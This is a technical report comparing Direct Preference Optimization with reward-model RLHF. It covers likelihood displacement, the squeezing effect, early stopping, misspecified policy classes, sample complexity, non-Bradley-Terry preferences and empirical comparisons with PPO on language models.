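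The same thing can happen in RLHF. Suppose an explicit reward model adds s points for each a and subtracts s for each c. The second stage of RLHF then produces the same bag-of-words policy, with t = s/β. The difference is again that developers can stop training the reward model at a finite s, and β then limits t.

### Measurements in language models

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call it *likelihood displacement* when the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls along with the training loss. Others had seen this earlier. According to *MaPPO* (2025), Pal and colleagues, who proposed a modified loss called DPO-Positive in 2024, and Tajwar and colleagues showed by analysis and experiment that DPO updates often lower the probability of the preferred response as well as the dispreferred one.

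Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, tracked how the probabilities of different responses changed during training. They took 5,000 pairs from each of two public datasets and trained six models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, first by imitating the preferred responses and then with DPO. For 500 of the prompts, they measured every 25 updates the log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses, rephrasings of each, and unrelated text. All of these fell during DPO, and only the model's most likely continuations gained probability. When they fed the model the preferred response and summed the log-probability of the most likely token at each position, the total rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data.

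They attribute this to a *squeezing effect*. Pushing down one token's probability raises the logit of every other token in proportion to that token's current probability. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.01, and training pushes down the last. After one large step, the first token has risen to 0.68, but the second and third have also dropped, to 0.25 and 0.06. The effect is strongest when the target was already unlikely, as is typical of responses written by another model. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) adds that DPO makes dispreferred responses less likely, so the squeezing intensifies late in training.

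Squeezing can't fully explain displacement. When two responses differ at a token but share everything before it, pushing one token up and the other down has opposite side effects on the remaining logits, and these cancel exactly. The cancellation fails only after the responses diverge, because the model then predicts their tokens in different contexts. But displacement occurs even when each response is a single token and the side effects therefore cancel.

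Razin and colleagues tested that case. They used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, fine-tuned each model to give the preferred one-word answer, and then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows some of the largest falls during training, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Preferred answer | Dispreferred answer | Probability of preferred answer | Answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
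| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | mostly forms of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | other spellings of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

They call displacement *benign* if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and *catastrophic* if they are much worse. The largest fall in the table, from 0.99 to 0.03, is benign because the model only spells "Yes" differently. Displacement is catastrophic if a model trained to say "No" rather than "Never" says "Yes" instead.

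Their explanation rests on how a language model computes logits. The model turns the prompt into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding, and multiplies it by another list stored for each token. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the list for "No" minus the list for "Never". Suppose the lists are (2, 1) for "No", (3, 0) for "Never" and (−2, 1) for "Yes", where the first number represents negation. The difference is then (−1, 1), which points away from negation because "Never" is more negative than "No". A unit step in that direction changes the logit of "No" by −1, that of "Never" by −3 and that of "Yes" by +3. The logit of "No" rises relative to that of "Never", as the loss requires, but the logit of "Yes" rises relative to both. The same thing happens in the three-token example, with word counts in place of meaning. The numbers here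 are invented, but the rule is the one in Razin and colleagues' theorems, with the token lists held fixed.

For longer responses, the analysis leads to a similarity score based on the hidden embeddings of the two responses, which Razin and colleagues call CHES. They sorted two public datasets by this score, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and trained models on each group separately. The higher the group's score, the more the probability of the preferred responses fell, and in the groups with the lowest scores it rose. Edit distance, which Pal and colleagues had suggested as a similarity measure, didn't predict the drops. Length may explain part of the result, because in pairs with high scores the dispreferred response was often longer than the preferred one.

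Razin and colleagues got similar results in these tests and the one-word tests when they replaced DPO with IPO. In the three-token example with β = 0.05, IPO would stop at t = 1/(4β) = 5, the bottom row of the table, where the probability of "a b" is close to zero.

Their most worrying result concerns safety training. They had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each write two responses to each unsafe prompt, marked refusals as preferred, and trained each model on its own pairs. For over 70 per cent of prompts both responses were refusals, so a separate reward model chose the preferred one. Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent and Llama's from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, with similar falls on held-out prompts. The models wrote the responses themselves, so a mismatch between the data and the reference model can't be the cause. Training only on pairs of two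 refusals, or only on pairs of two non-refusals, also lowered the refusal rate, which fits the similarity explanation.

In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) followed individual responses over a longer run, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts, with β = 0.01 and four passes through the data. Of the preferred summaries that lost probability in the first pass, 99.63 per cent lost more in each of the next three.

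The implicit reward of preferred responses can also rise before it falls. In a test on models that process images as well as text, *ACPO* (2026) reports that the average under DPO rose at first, then declined after about 1,000 steps and ended near +2. Since that is above zero, the preferred responses probably remained more likely than under the reference model, so the reward fell from its peak without displacement in Razin and colleagues' sense. Dispreferred responses ended near −25. The resulting margin of 27 corresponds to a predicted chance of about two in a trillion that the dispreferred response would win, which is more certainty than any human judgement could justify.

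### Should the probabilities fall?

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, argue that developers should expect the fall. Their argument starts from an identity that holds for any policy:

average of β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π_ref = −β KL(π_ref, π).

The right-hand side is zero at the start of training and negative as soon as the policy differs from the reference, so the average implicit reward of the reference's own responses has to fall. The implicit reward of a preferred response can still rise. In the two-response calculation at the start of this report, the implicit rewards were 0.47 for A, the preferred response, and −0.92 for B, and their average is negative.

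Developers often create the reference model by fine-tuning on the preferred responses in the same dataset. If this works perfectly, responses drawn from the reference are distributed like the preferred ones, so the identity applies directly to the preferred responses. They are then already as probable as the reference can make them, and any change to the model makes them less probable.

Rafailov and colleagues support this with two runs of a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Reddit summaries. When the model was fine-tuned first, the implicit rewards of both responses fell. Without fine-tuning, the implicit rewards of the preferred responses stayed above zero and showed little trend. Ren and Sutherland also found that longer fine-tuning made the later decline worse, though they would expect this anyway, because fine-tuning concentrates probability on fewer tokens, which strengthens the squeezing.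 Prior fine-tuning can't be the only cause, because Razin and colleagues found displacement in one-word answers from models that had not been fine-tuned first.

Even where the identity applies, it doesn't show that the fall is good, because it holds both for a policy that has improved and for one that has collapsed. Rafailov and colleagues themselves warn that shifting probability from all the responses in the data to extrapolated ones could cause overfitting. Song and colleagues make a stronger case that the fall can be good. In their example, described earlier, shared features correctly lead the model to a better response than either in the data. But the three-token example has the same structure, so the table above also shows a success if "a a" really is the best answer.

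Pipano and colleagues reach the fall by another route. They consider a version of the RLHF objective whose penalty covers only the responses in the dataset, and prove that its solutions fit the same DPO loss. Moving probability to an unseen response is then free. If the best unseen response has reward r_out, a response y in the data ends up with

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp((r(y) − r_out)/β − 1),

which is at most 37 per cent of its reference probability whenever some unseen response is at least as good. The lemma doesn't predict what training will do, since many other policies also minimise the loss. But it does show that a general fall is compatible with a perfect fit, even when the unseen responses that gain are favoured only because nothing penalises them.

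The log-probability of preferred responses therefore can't settle the question by itself. A better test is to look at which responses gained probability. Ren and Sutherland's data count against the idea that the model had shifted to other wordings of the preferred answer, because the log-probability of rephrasings fell faster than that of the original. However, ChatGPT wrote those rephrasings, and the model may have had equally good wordings of its own. The refusal experiment is more decisive because refusing was known to be the right behaviour, and the models refused less often.

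Another test is to run two-stage RLHF on the same pairs from the same reference and compare how far the log-probabilities of responses fall. If the reward lies between −R and R, the earlier limit on gains also applies to losses, so no response can lose more than 2R/β in log-probability, which is 20 for R = 1 and β = 0.1. A larger fall under DPO would mean that no reward in that range could account for it. A similar fall under both methods would suggest that the KL-penalised objective itself causes it.

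Whether displacement is harmful probably depends on the task. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved general instruction-following, which suggests that displacement is frequently harmless there. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning. One would expect harm there because few responses to a mathematical problem are correct, so probability that moves away from a correct response is likely to go to a wrong one.

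### Early stopping

In practice, developers avoid the worst of this by training only briefly. In Pipano and colleagues' run, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's in 51.8 per cent of cases after one pass through the data, 45.0 per cent after two and 34.7 per cent after four. Some of the summarisation models described earlier peaked sooner, after a quarter of one pass.

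Choosing when to stop training is harder. In the three-token example, "a b" is most likely at t = 0.83, where the loss is 0.17 for β = 1 and 0.61 for β = 0.1, so no single loss value marks the peak. A held-out pair that also favoured a over c would not help, because its loss would keep falling too. Barla and colleagues argue more generally that validation loss is an unreliable signal for stopping, since it only loosely tracks the quality of what the model writes. Developers can instead sample responses at intervals during training and have people or a trusted model judge them, but this is slower and gives up some of DPO's simplicity.

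There may also be no good moment to stop training. The early rise in the probability of "a b" depends on the uniform reference. If the reference already had logits of (2, 0, −2), training would start beyond the peak and "a b" would lose probability from the first step. Fine-tuned language models are usually far from uniform, so many preferred responses may also start beyond their peak.

Training also has to stop at the same point for every pair. Fisch and colleagues expect that stopping early enough to protect pairs of similar responses will leave pairs of more distinct responses underfitted. This problem may be less severe than they expect, because distinct responses also separate faster in the bag-of-words model. The gap grows by 6 for each unit of t when "a b" is compared with "c c", but by only 2 when it is compared with "b c". Razin and colleagues confirmed, using grouped pairs, that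 the same training procedure can raise the probability of preferred responses in one part of a dataset and sharply lower it in another.

Early stopping also changes what β means. In the three-token example, a run that stops at t has reached the exact RLHF optimum for a reward of βt per a and −βt per c. That reward depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, and nobody chose it or estimated it from people's judgements. The learning rate and the number of steps therefore determine much of what the data and β determine in the derivation of DPO.

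## Policies too limited to express the reward

Most of the failures described so far, including infinite gaps and undetermined probabilities, would disappear with enough labels per pair and enough responses per prompt. But a policy class that is too small causes an error that remains even with unlimited data, full coverage and exact optimisation.

The equivalence requires the policy class to contain a policy whose implicit reward matches the true reward, up to a shift for each prompt. Such a policy predicts every pair correctly, so it minimises the population loss whichever pairs people compared. If the class contains no such policy, fitting some pairs better means fitting others worse. The loss weights each pair by how often it appears in the data, so the mix of comparisons affects which policy DPO returns.

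### Three responses and one adjustable number

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, gives an example small enough to solve by hand. Three responses, a1, a2 and a3, have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The reference is uniform, and the policy has a single parameter θ:

π_θ = (e^θ, e^(−θ), 1) / (e^θ + e^(−θ) + 1).

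Lowering θ moves probability from a1 to a2, the best response, so a good policy has a negative θ.

The implicit reward gap between a1 and a3 is βθ and the true gap is 1, so DPO trained only on comparisons of those two responses would learn βθ = 1. With only a1 and a2 compared, it would learn βθ = −0.5, and with only a2 and a3, βθ = −2. No single value fits all three pairs, so DPO learns a compromise that depends on how often each pair appears in the data.

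The table gives the paper's results for two mixes of comparisons. It also adds an exact RLHF solution for β = 1, the value that reproduces the DPO and IPO results.

| Method | Comparisons (a1–a2, a2–a3, a1–a3) | θ | Policy (a1, a2, a3) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | none | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO | 5, 5, 50 | 0.40 | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 0.90 |
| IPO | 5, 5, 50 | 0.10 | 0.37, 0.30, 0.33 | 0.97 |
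| DPO | 10, 10, 10 | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 1.17 |
| RLHF with the true reward | any | −1.00 | 0.09, 0.66, 0.25 | 1.42 |

With the lopsided mix, DPO makes the best response less likely and lowers the expected reward below that of the untrained reference. The labels don't cause this, since these policies minimise the population loss. RLHF with an accurate reward model can't lower the expected reward in this way, whatever the policy class, because it can always keep the reference, which incurs no KL penalty.

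DPO also moves the wrong way with mixes less extreme than 50 to 5. Setting the derivative of the loss at θ = 0 to zero shows that this happens whenever the number of a1–a3 comparisons exceeds twice the number of a1–a2 comparisons plus 1.65 times the number of a2–a3 comparisons. If a1–a2 and a2–a3 comparisons are equally common, the threshold is reached when a1–a3 comparisons make up about 65 per cent of the data. Such a mix could easily arise if another model wrote the responses. For example, a model that gives a1 and a3 equally often produces it whenever it gives a2 less than 12 per cent of the time.

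Drawing the pairs from the reference policy helps, but DPO can still disagree with RLHF when the policy class is limited. The two agree when β is large and the reward gaps are small, because the logistic function σ is then close to a straight line. With large gaps the agreement fails. Suppose the rewards are 10, 1 and 0, the reference is uniform, and the logits are 0.3θ, −θ and θ. RLHF gives a positive θ. DPO with β = 1 and equally common pairs gives a θ of about −0.1, which lowers the expected reward from 3.67 to 3.62. σ is nearly the same at a gap of 10 as at a gap of 5, so the pair with rewards 1 and 0, the only one with a small gap, has too much influence.

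The paper concludes that global coverage, the coverage condition in the guarantee that Song and colleagues proved for DPO, does not by itself make DPO safe. The uniform reference satisfies this condition with a constant of 3, since no policy can make a response more than three times as likely as it is under the reference. This doesn't contradict their theorem, which also assumes an accurate implicit reward. In the first example, the implicit reward's average squared error is at least 0.5 for every θ, so the theorem's bound is too large to be useful.

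### The geometry, and a repair

Each possible reward function is a point in a space with one coordinate for every combination of prompt and response. The implicit rewards of a policy with d parameters form a d-dimensional surface in that space. According to Proposition 1 of the paper, minimising the population DPO loss finds the point on the surface closest to the true reward. The distance is the KL divergence between the true and predicted win probabilities, summed over pairs and weighted by the number of comparisons. Changing the weights moves the closest point unless the true reward lies on the surface, where the distance is zero for any weights.

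RLHF ends up elsewhere because its second stage ignores part of the reward. When β is large, the policy stays near the reference, and the optimal parameters depend on the reward only through

average of r(x,y) ∇log π_ref(y|x) over responses drawn from π_ref,

where ∇log π_ref(y|x) lists how much a small change in each parameter would change the log-probability of y. Two rewards with the same average lead to the same policy. In the three-response example the average is proportional to r(a1) − r(a2). The reward of a3 has no effect, since a small change in θ moves probability only between a1 and a2. DPO nevertheless fits the comparisons that involve a3, and they pull θ away from the right answer.

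The proposed fix, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of each response and fits the offsets together with the policy. It constrains the offsets so that using them as a reward would not move the RLHF policy. In the example, this means a1 and a2 must have the same offset. The true reward (1, 2, 0) then splits exactly into −0.5 × (1, −1, 0), which the policy can express, and offsets of (1.5, 1.5, 0). All three comparisons fit perfectly, so their frequencies no longer matter. AuxDPO reaches θ = −0.50 and an expected reward of 1.20 with either mix in the table. This reward is higher than DPO's 0.90, but at β = 1 the policy is only halfway to the RLHF optimum of θ = −1.00, because the constraint comes from an approximation that holds for large β.

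The theory fits language models less well. The dataset version has two offsets per pair, and the paper notes that a model usually has far more parameters than there are pairs. The gradients of the recorded responses are then probably linearly independent. If they are, only zero offsets satisfy the constraint exactly, and AuxDPO reduces to DPO. The large-model implementation applies the constraint as a penalty within each batch and adds a small term that keeps the offsets away from zero. Any benefit may therefore come from something other than the geometry.

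AuxDPO scored higher than DPO and IPO when the paper tested Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options each. Before preference training, the model answered 25.4 per cent correctly. After training on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, it scored 27.1 with DPO, 31.7 with IPO and 39.3 with AuxDPO. After training on preference pairs made from MMLU-Pro's own questions, the scores were 46.6, 47.2 and 52.0 respectively. In a separate test that froze parts of smaller models, AuxDPO's advantage was especially clear when only the last layer or a small adapter could change, as one would expect if limited policies were the problem. However, the experiments include no two-stage RLHF run, so they don't show that AuxDPO brings a language model closer to the RLHF policy.

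### When the reward model is the weaker one

RLHF does better than DPO in the three-response example only because its reward model can express rewards of 1, 2 and 0. If the reward model were as limited as the policy, it would make the same compromise as DPO, and the second stage would produce the same policy as DPO. Shi and colleagues, whose paper appeared at ICML 2026, compare the methods for each combination of strong and weak models, again with unlimited data and exact optimisation.

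| Can the reward model express the true reward? | Does the policy class contain the optimal policy? | Which method does better? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Neither |
| Yes | No | RLHF, or a tie |
| No | Yes | DPO, or a tie |
| No | No | Depends on the two classes |

The proofs mostly use the same policy family as above. To show that RLHF can win, Shi and colleagues give a1 and a2 a reward of 1 and a3 a reward of 0. The comparisons are now symmetric between a1 and a2, so DPO leaves θ at zero for every β and never learns to avoid a3. RLHF can avoid a3 by raising or lowering θ, since either change favours one good response at the expense of the other two. With β = 0.1, the best policy in the class gives nearly all its probability to one good response and scores 0.89 on the KL-penalised objective, compared with 0.67 for DPO. (The misspecification paper calls this reward degenerate, because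 DPO merely fails to move, whereas in its own example DPO makes the policy worse.)

The result reverses when the policy is unrestricted and the reward model is restricted instead. Suppose the reward model must score a3 halfway between a1 and a2. The best fit is a constant reward, so RLHF returns the reference policy, while DPO finds the optimal policy. A small or badly trained reward model can therefore make two-stage RLHF worse than DPO, even with perfect data.

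If the reward model and the policy are too limited in exactly the same way, RLHF and DPO return the same policy. Online DPO, which collects comparisons of responses sampled from the current policy during training, can beat both. Shi and colleagues show this in an example with rewards of 24, 12 and 0 for responses a1, a2 and a3, β = 1, and a limit of 4 on the log-odds of a1 against a2. With a fixed dataset in which all pairs are equally common, the log-odds settle at about 1.5, which gives a1 a probability of 0.59. Comparisons between a2 and a3 keep the log-odds from rising further, because this policy class can only raise a2 above a3 by lowering a1. An online policy produces fewer of those comparisons as it shifts towards a1, so the log-odds rise to the limit of 4 and a1's probability reaches 0.87.

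Fresh samples don't always help DPO. With rewards of 12, 12 and 0, online DPO stays at the uniform policy, as ordinary DPO does, even with a sampler designed to bring its gradient closer to that of RLHF. When neither the reward model nor the policy model is adequate and one model's class contains the other's, either RLHF or DPO can perform better. Some of the constructions used to show this are contrived, including one whose reward class has a single member.

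Which row of the table describes language models? Shi and colleagues argue that a policy is more likely to fall short than a reward model of the same size. A reward model scores a finished response, but a policy writes one token at a time, so at each token it has to reflect the value of everything that might follow. For the optimal policy, that value is

β log(average of exp(r/β) over the reference's continuations).

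Suppose β = 1 and a response can open in two ways. After the first opening, half of the reference's continuations have reward 2 and half have reward 0. After the second, all have reward 1. The average rewards are equal, but the values are 1.43 and 1, so the optimal policy raises the log-odds of the first opening by 0.43. A reward model doesn't have to represent that number. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't establish that the policies people train are too small in practice.

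Small experiments with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) agreed with the table. Shi and colleagues used an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. RLHF did better than online DPO when they froze half of the policy's layers. They gave RLHF the true reward directly in this comparison, so it shows the effect of a limited policy without any reward-model error. Online DPO did better when they trained only the last block and output layer of the reward model, without restricting the policy.

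### How many comparisons each method needs

Even when both models can express what they need to, one may need more data than the other. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, made an early comparison. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d_R features and that the logits of the policy are weighted sums of d_P features. With n comparisons, and leaving aside the cost of the KL penalty, their bounds on the shortfall in expected reward grow in proportion to

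√(d_R/n) for RLHF and d_P/(βn) for DPO.

Choosing β in proportion to √(d_P/n) turns the DPO bound into √(d_P/n). If the reward has 100 features and the policy has 10,000, DPO would need about a hundred times as many comparisons as reward-model reinforcement learning for the same bound.

When the features are identical, both methods fit the same reward functions to the same labels, and Shi and colleagues point out that they need equally many samples. The two bounds still have different powers of n in this case, which would favour DPO with enough data, but that difference must come from the proofs. Nika and colleagues also find that when the reward model can't express the true reward, the RLHF bound keeps a constant error however much data there is, while DPO can reduce the corresponding term by lowering β as the data grow. That fits the case above in which a weak reward model favours DPO.

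Shi and colleagues find a gap between the methods even when d_R and d_P are equal. In their construction, a response consists of two tokens, a and b, and its reward is

r(a,b) = β w·ψ(a) + β e_1·ψ(a,b).

Here ψ stands for a list of d features, and e_1 picks out the first of them. The weights w are sparse, with only k of the d entries nonzero. To simplify the problem, both methods are given the weights for the second token and have to learn only those for the first.

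The reward model has to learn w. The policy has to learn w plus the value of the possible second tokens, and that value can depend on all d features, so its target is no longer sparse. Shi and colleagues fit the reward model with an ℓ1 penalty, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights and so drives most of them to zero. They measure the average squared error of the learned reward gaps and prove that, up to constants and minor factors, it is

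at most √(k log d / n) for the reward model, and at least d/n for DPO.

With d = 1,000 features, of which k = 5 matter, and n = 10,000 comparisons, √(k log d / n) is about 0.06 and d/n is 0.10. But d/n falls faster as n grows, and the two are equal at n = d²/(k log d), about 29,000 comparisons here. Beyond that point, the theorem no longer shows an advantage for RLHF. For the quality of the final policy, the corresponding rates are (k log d / n)^(1/4) and d/n, each multiplied by a factor that depends on the data. Without those factors, the rates cross at only about 3,100 comparisons. The advantage is therefore proven only for small datasets, though a sharper analysis might extend it to larger ones.

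The gap also depends on the penalty. Without it, both methods would fit the same set of reward functions and have the same best fits. In this construction, one could give DPO the same advantage by calculating the value of the second token and penalising only the rest of the policy's weights. This is impractical for a language model because the value is an average over an enormous number of continuations. With RLHF, one can instead build in the assumption that rewards are simple by penalising the separate reward model.

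In a test on GPT-2 Large with 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, explicit reward models did better than DPO's implicit rewards as the data shrank. This supports the claim about sample size but doesn't test the explanation, because the experiment doesn't guarantee that the reward is sparse.

### Preferences that no reward can express

The examples so far assume that a true reward exists and that human preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. If preferences don't follow that model, a larger policy won't reduce the resulting error. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates this error from the effects of a limited model and limited data.

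Their test uses log-odds, the logit of a preference probability. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds for a pair equal the difference between its rewards, so they cancel around any three responses:

(r(y1) − r(y2)) + (r(y2) − r(y3)) + (r(y3) − r(y1)) = 0.

The converse also holds. If the log-odds sum to zero around every triangle, some reward function reproduces all the preferences.

The first three responses in Azar and colleagues' four-response experiment fail this test badly. Response y1 beats y2 with probability 0.99, y2 beats y3 with probability 0.75, and y3 beats y1 with probability 0.75. The log-odds are 4.6, 1.1 and 1.1, which sum to 6.8. Preferences can also fail the test without forming a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with probability 0.8, the order is consistent, but the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A sum to 1.4.

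Wills and colleagues measure the overall violation with the *triangle-curl*, I, which is the average squared sum over random triples of responses. They prove that the lowest excess loss of an unrestricted score is at most I/24, where excess loss means the loss above that of the best possible predictor of the labels. It is also at least δ²I/6 if all predicted and true probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. For the cycle of 0.99, 0.75 and 0.75 with equally common responses, I is 10.3, so the lowest excess loss must be between about 0.0002 and 0.43. Solving for the best Bradley-Terry fit gives 0.18. The triangle-curl therefore shows exactly whether there is any excess loss, but gives only a rough estimate of how much.

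The loss understates how poorly that fit ranks the responses. It puts y1 first, y3 second and y2 last, which gets two of the three pairs backwards and would agree with people on only 50 per cent of comparisons between different responses. Ranking y1 first, y2 second and y3 last would agree on 66 per cent. The near-unanimous preference for y1 over y2 has so much weight in the loss that it distorts how the fit ranks the other two pairs.

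For finite data, Wills and colleagues assume that the scores come from a neural network and that training clips them to lie between −B and B. With probability at least 1 − α, the excess loss of the best fit to n comparisons is at most

C (L_0 N_0)^(−4h/D) + I/24 + 8R_n + 2M √(log(2/α)/(2n)), with M = log(1 + e^(2B)).

The first term reflects the limits of the network. L_0 and N_0 set its depth and width, D is the number of input dimensions, h measures how smooth the best score function is, and C is a constant. R_n measures how well the network could fit random labels, so it tends to rise with the network's size. The last term covers sampling error and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. It is 0.27 for B = 5, α = 0.05 and 10,000 comparisons. Only I/24 depends on neither the network's size nor the amount of data.

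The formula is more useful for separating these errors than for predicting them. With 1,000 input dimensions and h = 1, making L_0 N_0 a million times larger reduces the first term by only about 5 per cent. The theorem also excludes deterministic preferences, whose log-odds are infinite. Wills and colleagues leave estimating the triangle-curl from real data to future work, so it isn't clear how large this error is in practice.

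This error, whatever its size, doesn't distinguish DPO from two-stage RLHF. A Bradley-Terry reward model also predicts preferences from differences between scores, so it makes the same error, as in the cyclic example in the opening section.

### Where the compared responses come from

If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and the policy class is unrestricted, the DPO optimum doesn't depend on how often each response appears in the data, as long as they all appear. It does depend on these frequencies when preferences don't follow the model. Suppose A beats both B and C with probability 0.6, and B beats C with probability 0.95. The table shows which response is ahead, and by how much in log-odds, for β = 1, a uniform reference and unlimited data.

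| Share of A, B and C among the sampled responses | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | B ahead of A by 0.22 | B ahead of A by 0.05 |
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | A ahead of B by 0.23 | A ahead of B by 0.06 |

A beats every other response, but B beats C by a much larger margin. When C is common in the comparisons, B's wins over C lead DPO to rank B above A. Two-stage RLHF with a Bradley-Terry reward model would make exactly the same switch.

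*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves that, for any number of responses above two, there are preferences with a consistent order for which IPO can rank the best response in any position except last, depending on the sampling distribution. For some other consistent orders, no sampling distribution makes IPO reproduce the whole order. But if one response beats every other, some sampling distribution always makes IPO rank it first. The proof constructs one that samples preferred responses more often.

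The triangle test also explains why IPO's result depends on sampling even when the Bradley-Terry model holds. In the earlier example with preferences of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.94, the log-odds sum to zero around the triangle, but IPO's target gaps do not. No policy can meet all three targets, so IPO fits a compromise that depends on how often each pair is sampled, as DPO did with the one-parameter policy.

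When developers train in rounds, each new policy can supply the responses for the next set of comparisons, and these shifts can build on one another. The sampling paper analyses three responses in a cycle, each beating the next with the same probability. Its condition implies that IPO never converges for β below about 0.14 if that probability is 0.75, all comparisons come from the current policy and the reference policy stays uniform. Each round shifts probability towards the response that beats the current most likely one, so the policy keeps cycling. The paper reports similar behaviour for DPO.

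## Language models trained both ways

Training runs on real language models rarely get close to the optimum of either method, so theory alone isn't enough to determine whether DPO and two-stage RLHF produce different models. Researchers have therefore trained the same models both ways. The first comparisons, in 2023, favoured DPO. Since 2024, most have favoured methods that train a separate reward model and use it to score fresh samples, and researchers now debate why.

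### DPO's early lead

In the paper that introduced DPO, Rafailov and colleagues first tested it on a task whose true reward they knew. They trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using a sentiment classifier both to label preferences and to score the results. Across 22 runs covering several methods, they recorded reward and KL divergence every 100 steps. DPO earned the highest reward at every level of KL divergence, even against a version of PPO trained directly on the classifier's score.

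DPO's win over PPO with the true reward mostly shows how far PPO fell short as an optimiser. For a given KL divergence from the reference, the exact RLHF solution for some β earns the most true reward possible. PPO with the true reward is meant to find that solution, so a better optimiser would at least have tied with DPO. DPO also did well even though the labels were deterministic, with the higher-scoring continuation always winning. This fits the view that the DPO loss's lack of a minimum matters little when training stops early.

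The next test used the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J and human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with human-written ones. DPO won about 61 per cent of these comparisons and PPO 57 per cent, each at its best sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is). Rafailov and colleagues then tested both models on news articles, which neither had trained on. DPO won 36 per cent of the comparisons and PPO 26 per cent, even though PPO had also trained on extra unlabelled Reddit posts.

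The choice of judge affected the result. In 272 direct comparisons, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58 per cent of the time. GPT-4 preferred DPO's 54 per cent of the time when its prompt also asked for concision, but 47 per cent with a simpler prompt.

For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues had no working PPO model. They tried a public one but could not find a prompt or temperature that made it better than its base model. They instead compared DPO with best-of-128 sampling, in which a reward model picks the best of 128 responses, and DPO did about as well or better. These results established DPO as an effective method that needs little compute, but the PPO side of the comparison was weak.

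### PPO after careful tuning

Xu and colleagues, whose theorem compares the solutions available to DPO and PPO, also investigated why PPO did badly in academic tests. They found that three changes helped: normalising the advantages (estimates of how much better a response did than expected), using much larger batches, and slowly updating the reference policy towards the policy being trained.

They first compared the methods on Anthropic's dialogue preferences, using Llama-2-7B. A reward model not used in training gave average scores of 0.53 to the fine-tuned starting model, 0.61 to DPO and 0.72 to PPO. GPT-4 rated PPO's response better in 42 per cent of comparisons and DPO's in 30 per cent, and the rest were ties. Excluding ties, PPO won 58 per cent of comparisons, the same share in which people had preferred DPO's summaries in 2023.

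Tuning explains little of PPO's lead in dialogue, because PPO already scored 0.71 without any of the three changes. In programming, tuning determined whether PPO improved the model or made it worse. On the introductory problems in APPS, a set of competitive programming tasks, the 34-billion-parameter starting model solved 38.6 per cent with five attempts. PPO lowered this to 18.0 per cent without the changes and raised it to 44.4 per cent with them.

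DPO failed badly on CodeContests, a harder set. Each model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten of them.

| Training | Test problems solved |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 15.2% |
| DPO | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 3.2% |
| PPO | 22.4% |

Iterative DPO repeatedly samples new responses from the current model, labels them and trains on them. After one pass through the data, the ordinary DPO model often wrote meaningless code. This fits the earlier suggestion that displacement is most harmful where few answers are correct.

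PPO had no learned reward model in the code experiments, so the gap between it and DPO does not compare two ways of using the same preferences. On APPS, PPO received a reward of 10 for a program that passed all the test cases and zero for any other, so every new program gave it new information about what works. Iterative DPO had access to the same test cases on APPS and is therefore the fairer comparison, but it solved only 34.2 per cent of the introductory problems, fewer than the starting model. However, for many problems none of its five samples was correct, and Xu and colleagues then used a solution from the dataset as the preferred response, which may be very unlike anything the model would write.

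### Changing the reference and the data

Xu and colleagues also varied DPO's starting point and data while training Llama-2-7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. They marked the more helpful response as preferred if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. The table shows the share of safe responses and a helpfulness score relative to a public model, where higher is better. "Alpaca" is a general instruction dataset, and "safe tuning" means further fine-tuning on SafeRLHF's safe responses.

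| Starting model and training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, no preference training | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| Alpaca, then PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| Alpaca, then DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| Safe tuning, then PPO | 99.6% | 4.47 |
| Safe tuning, then DPO | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
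| Iterative DPO, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |

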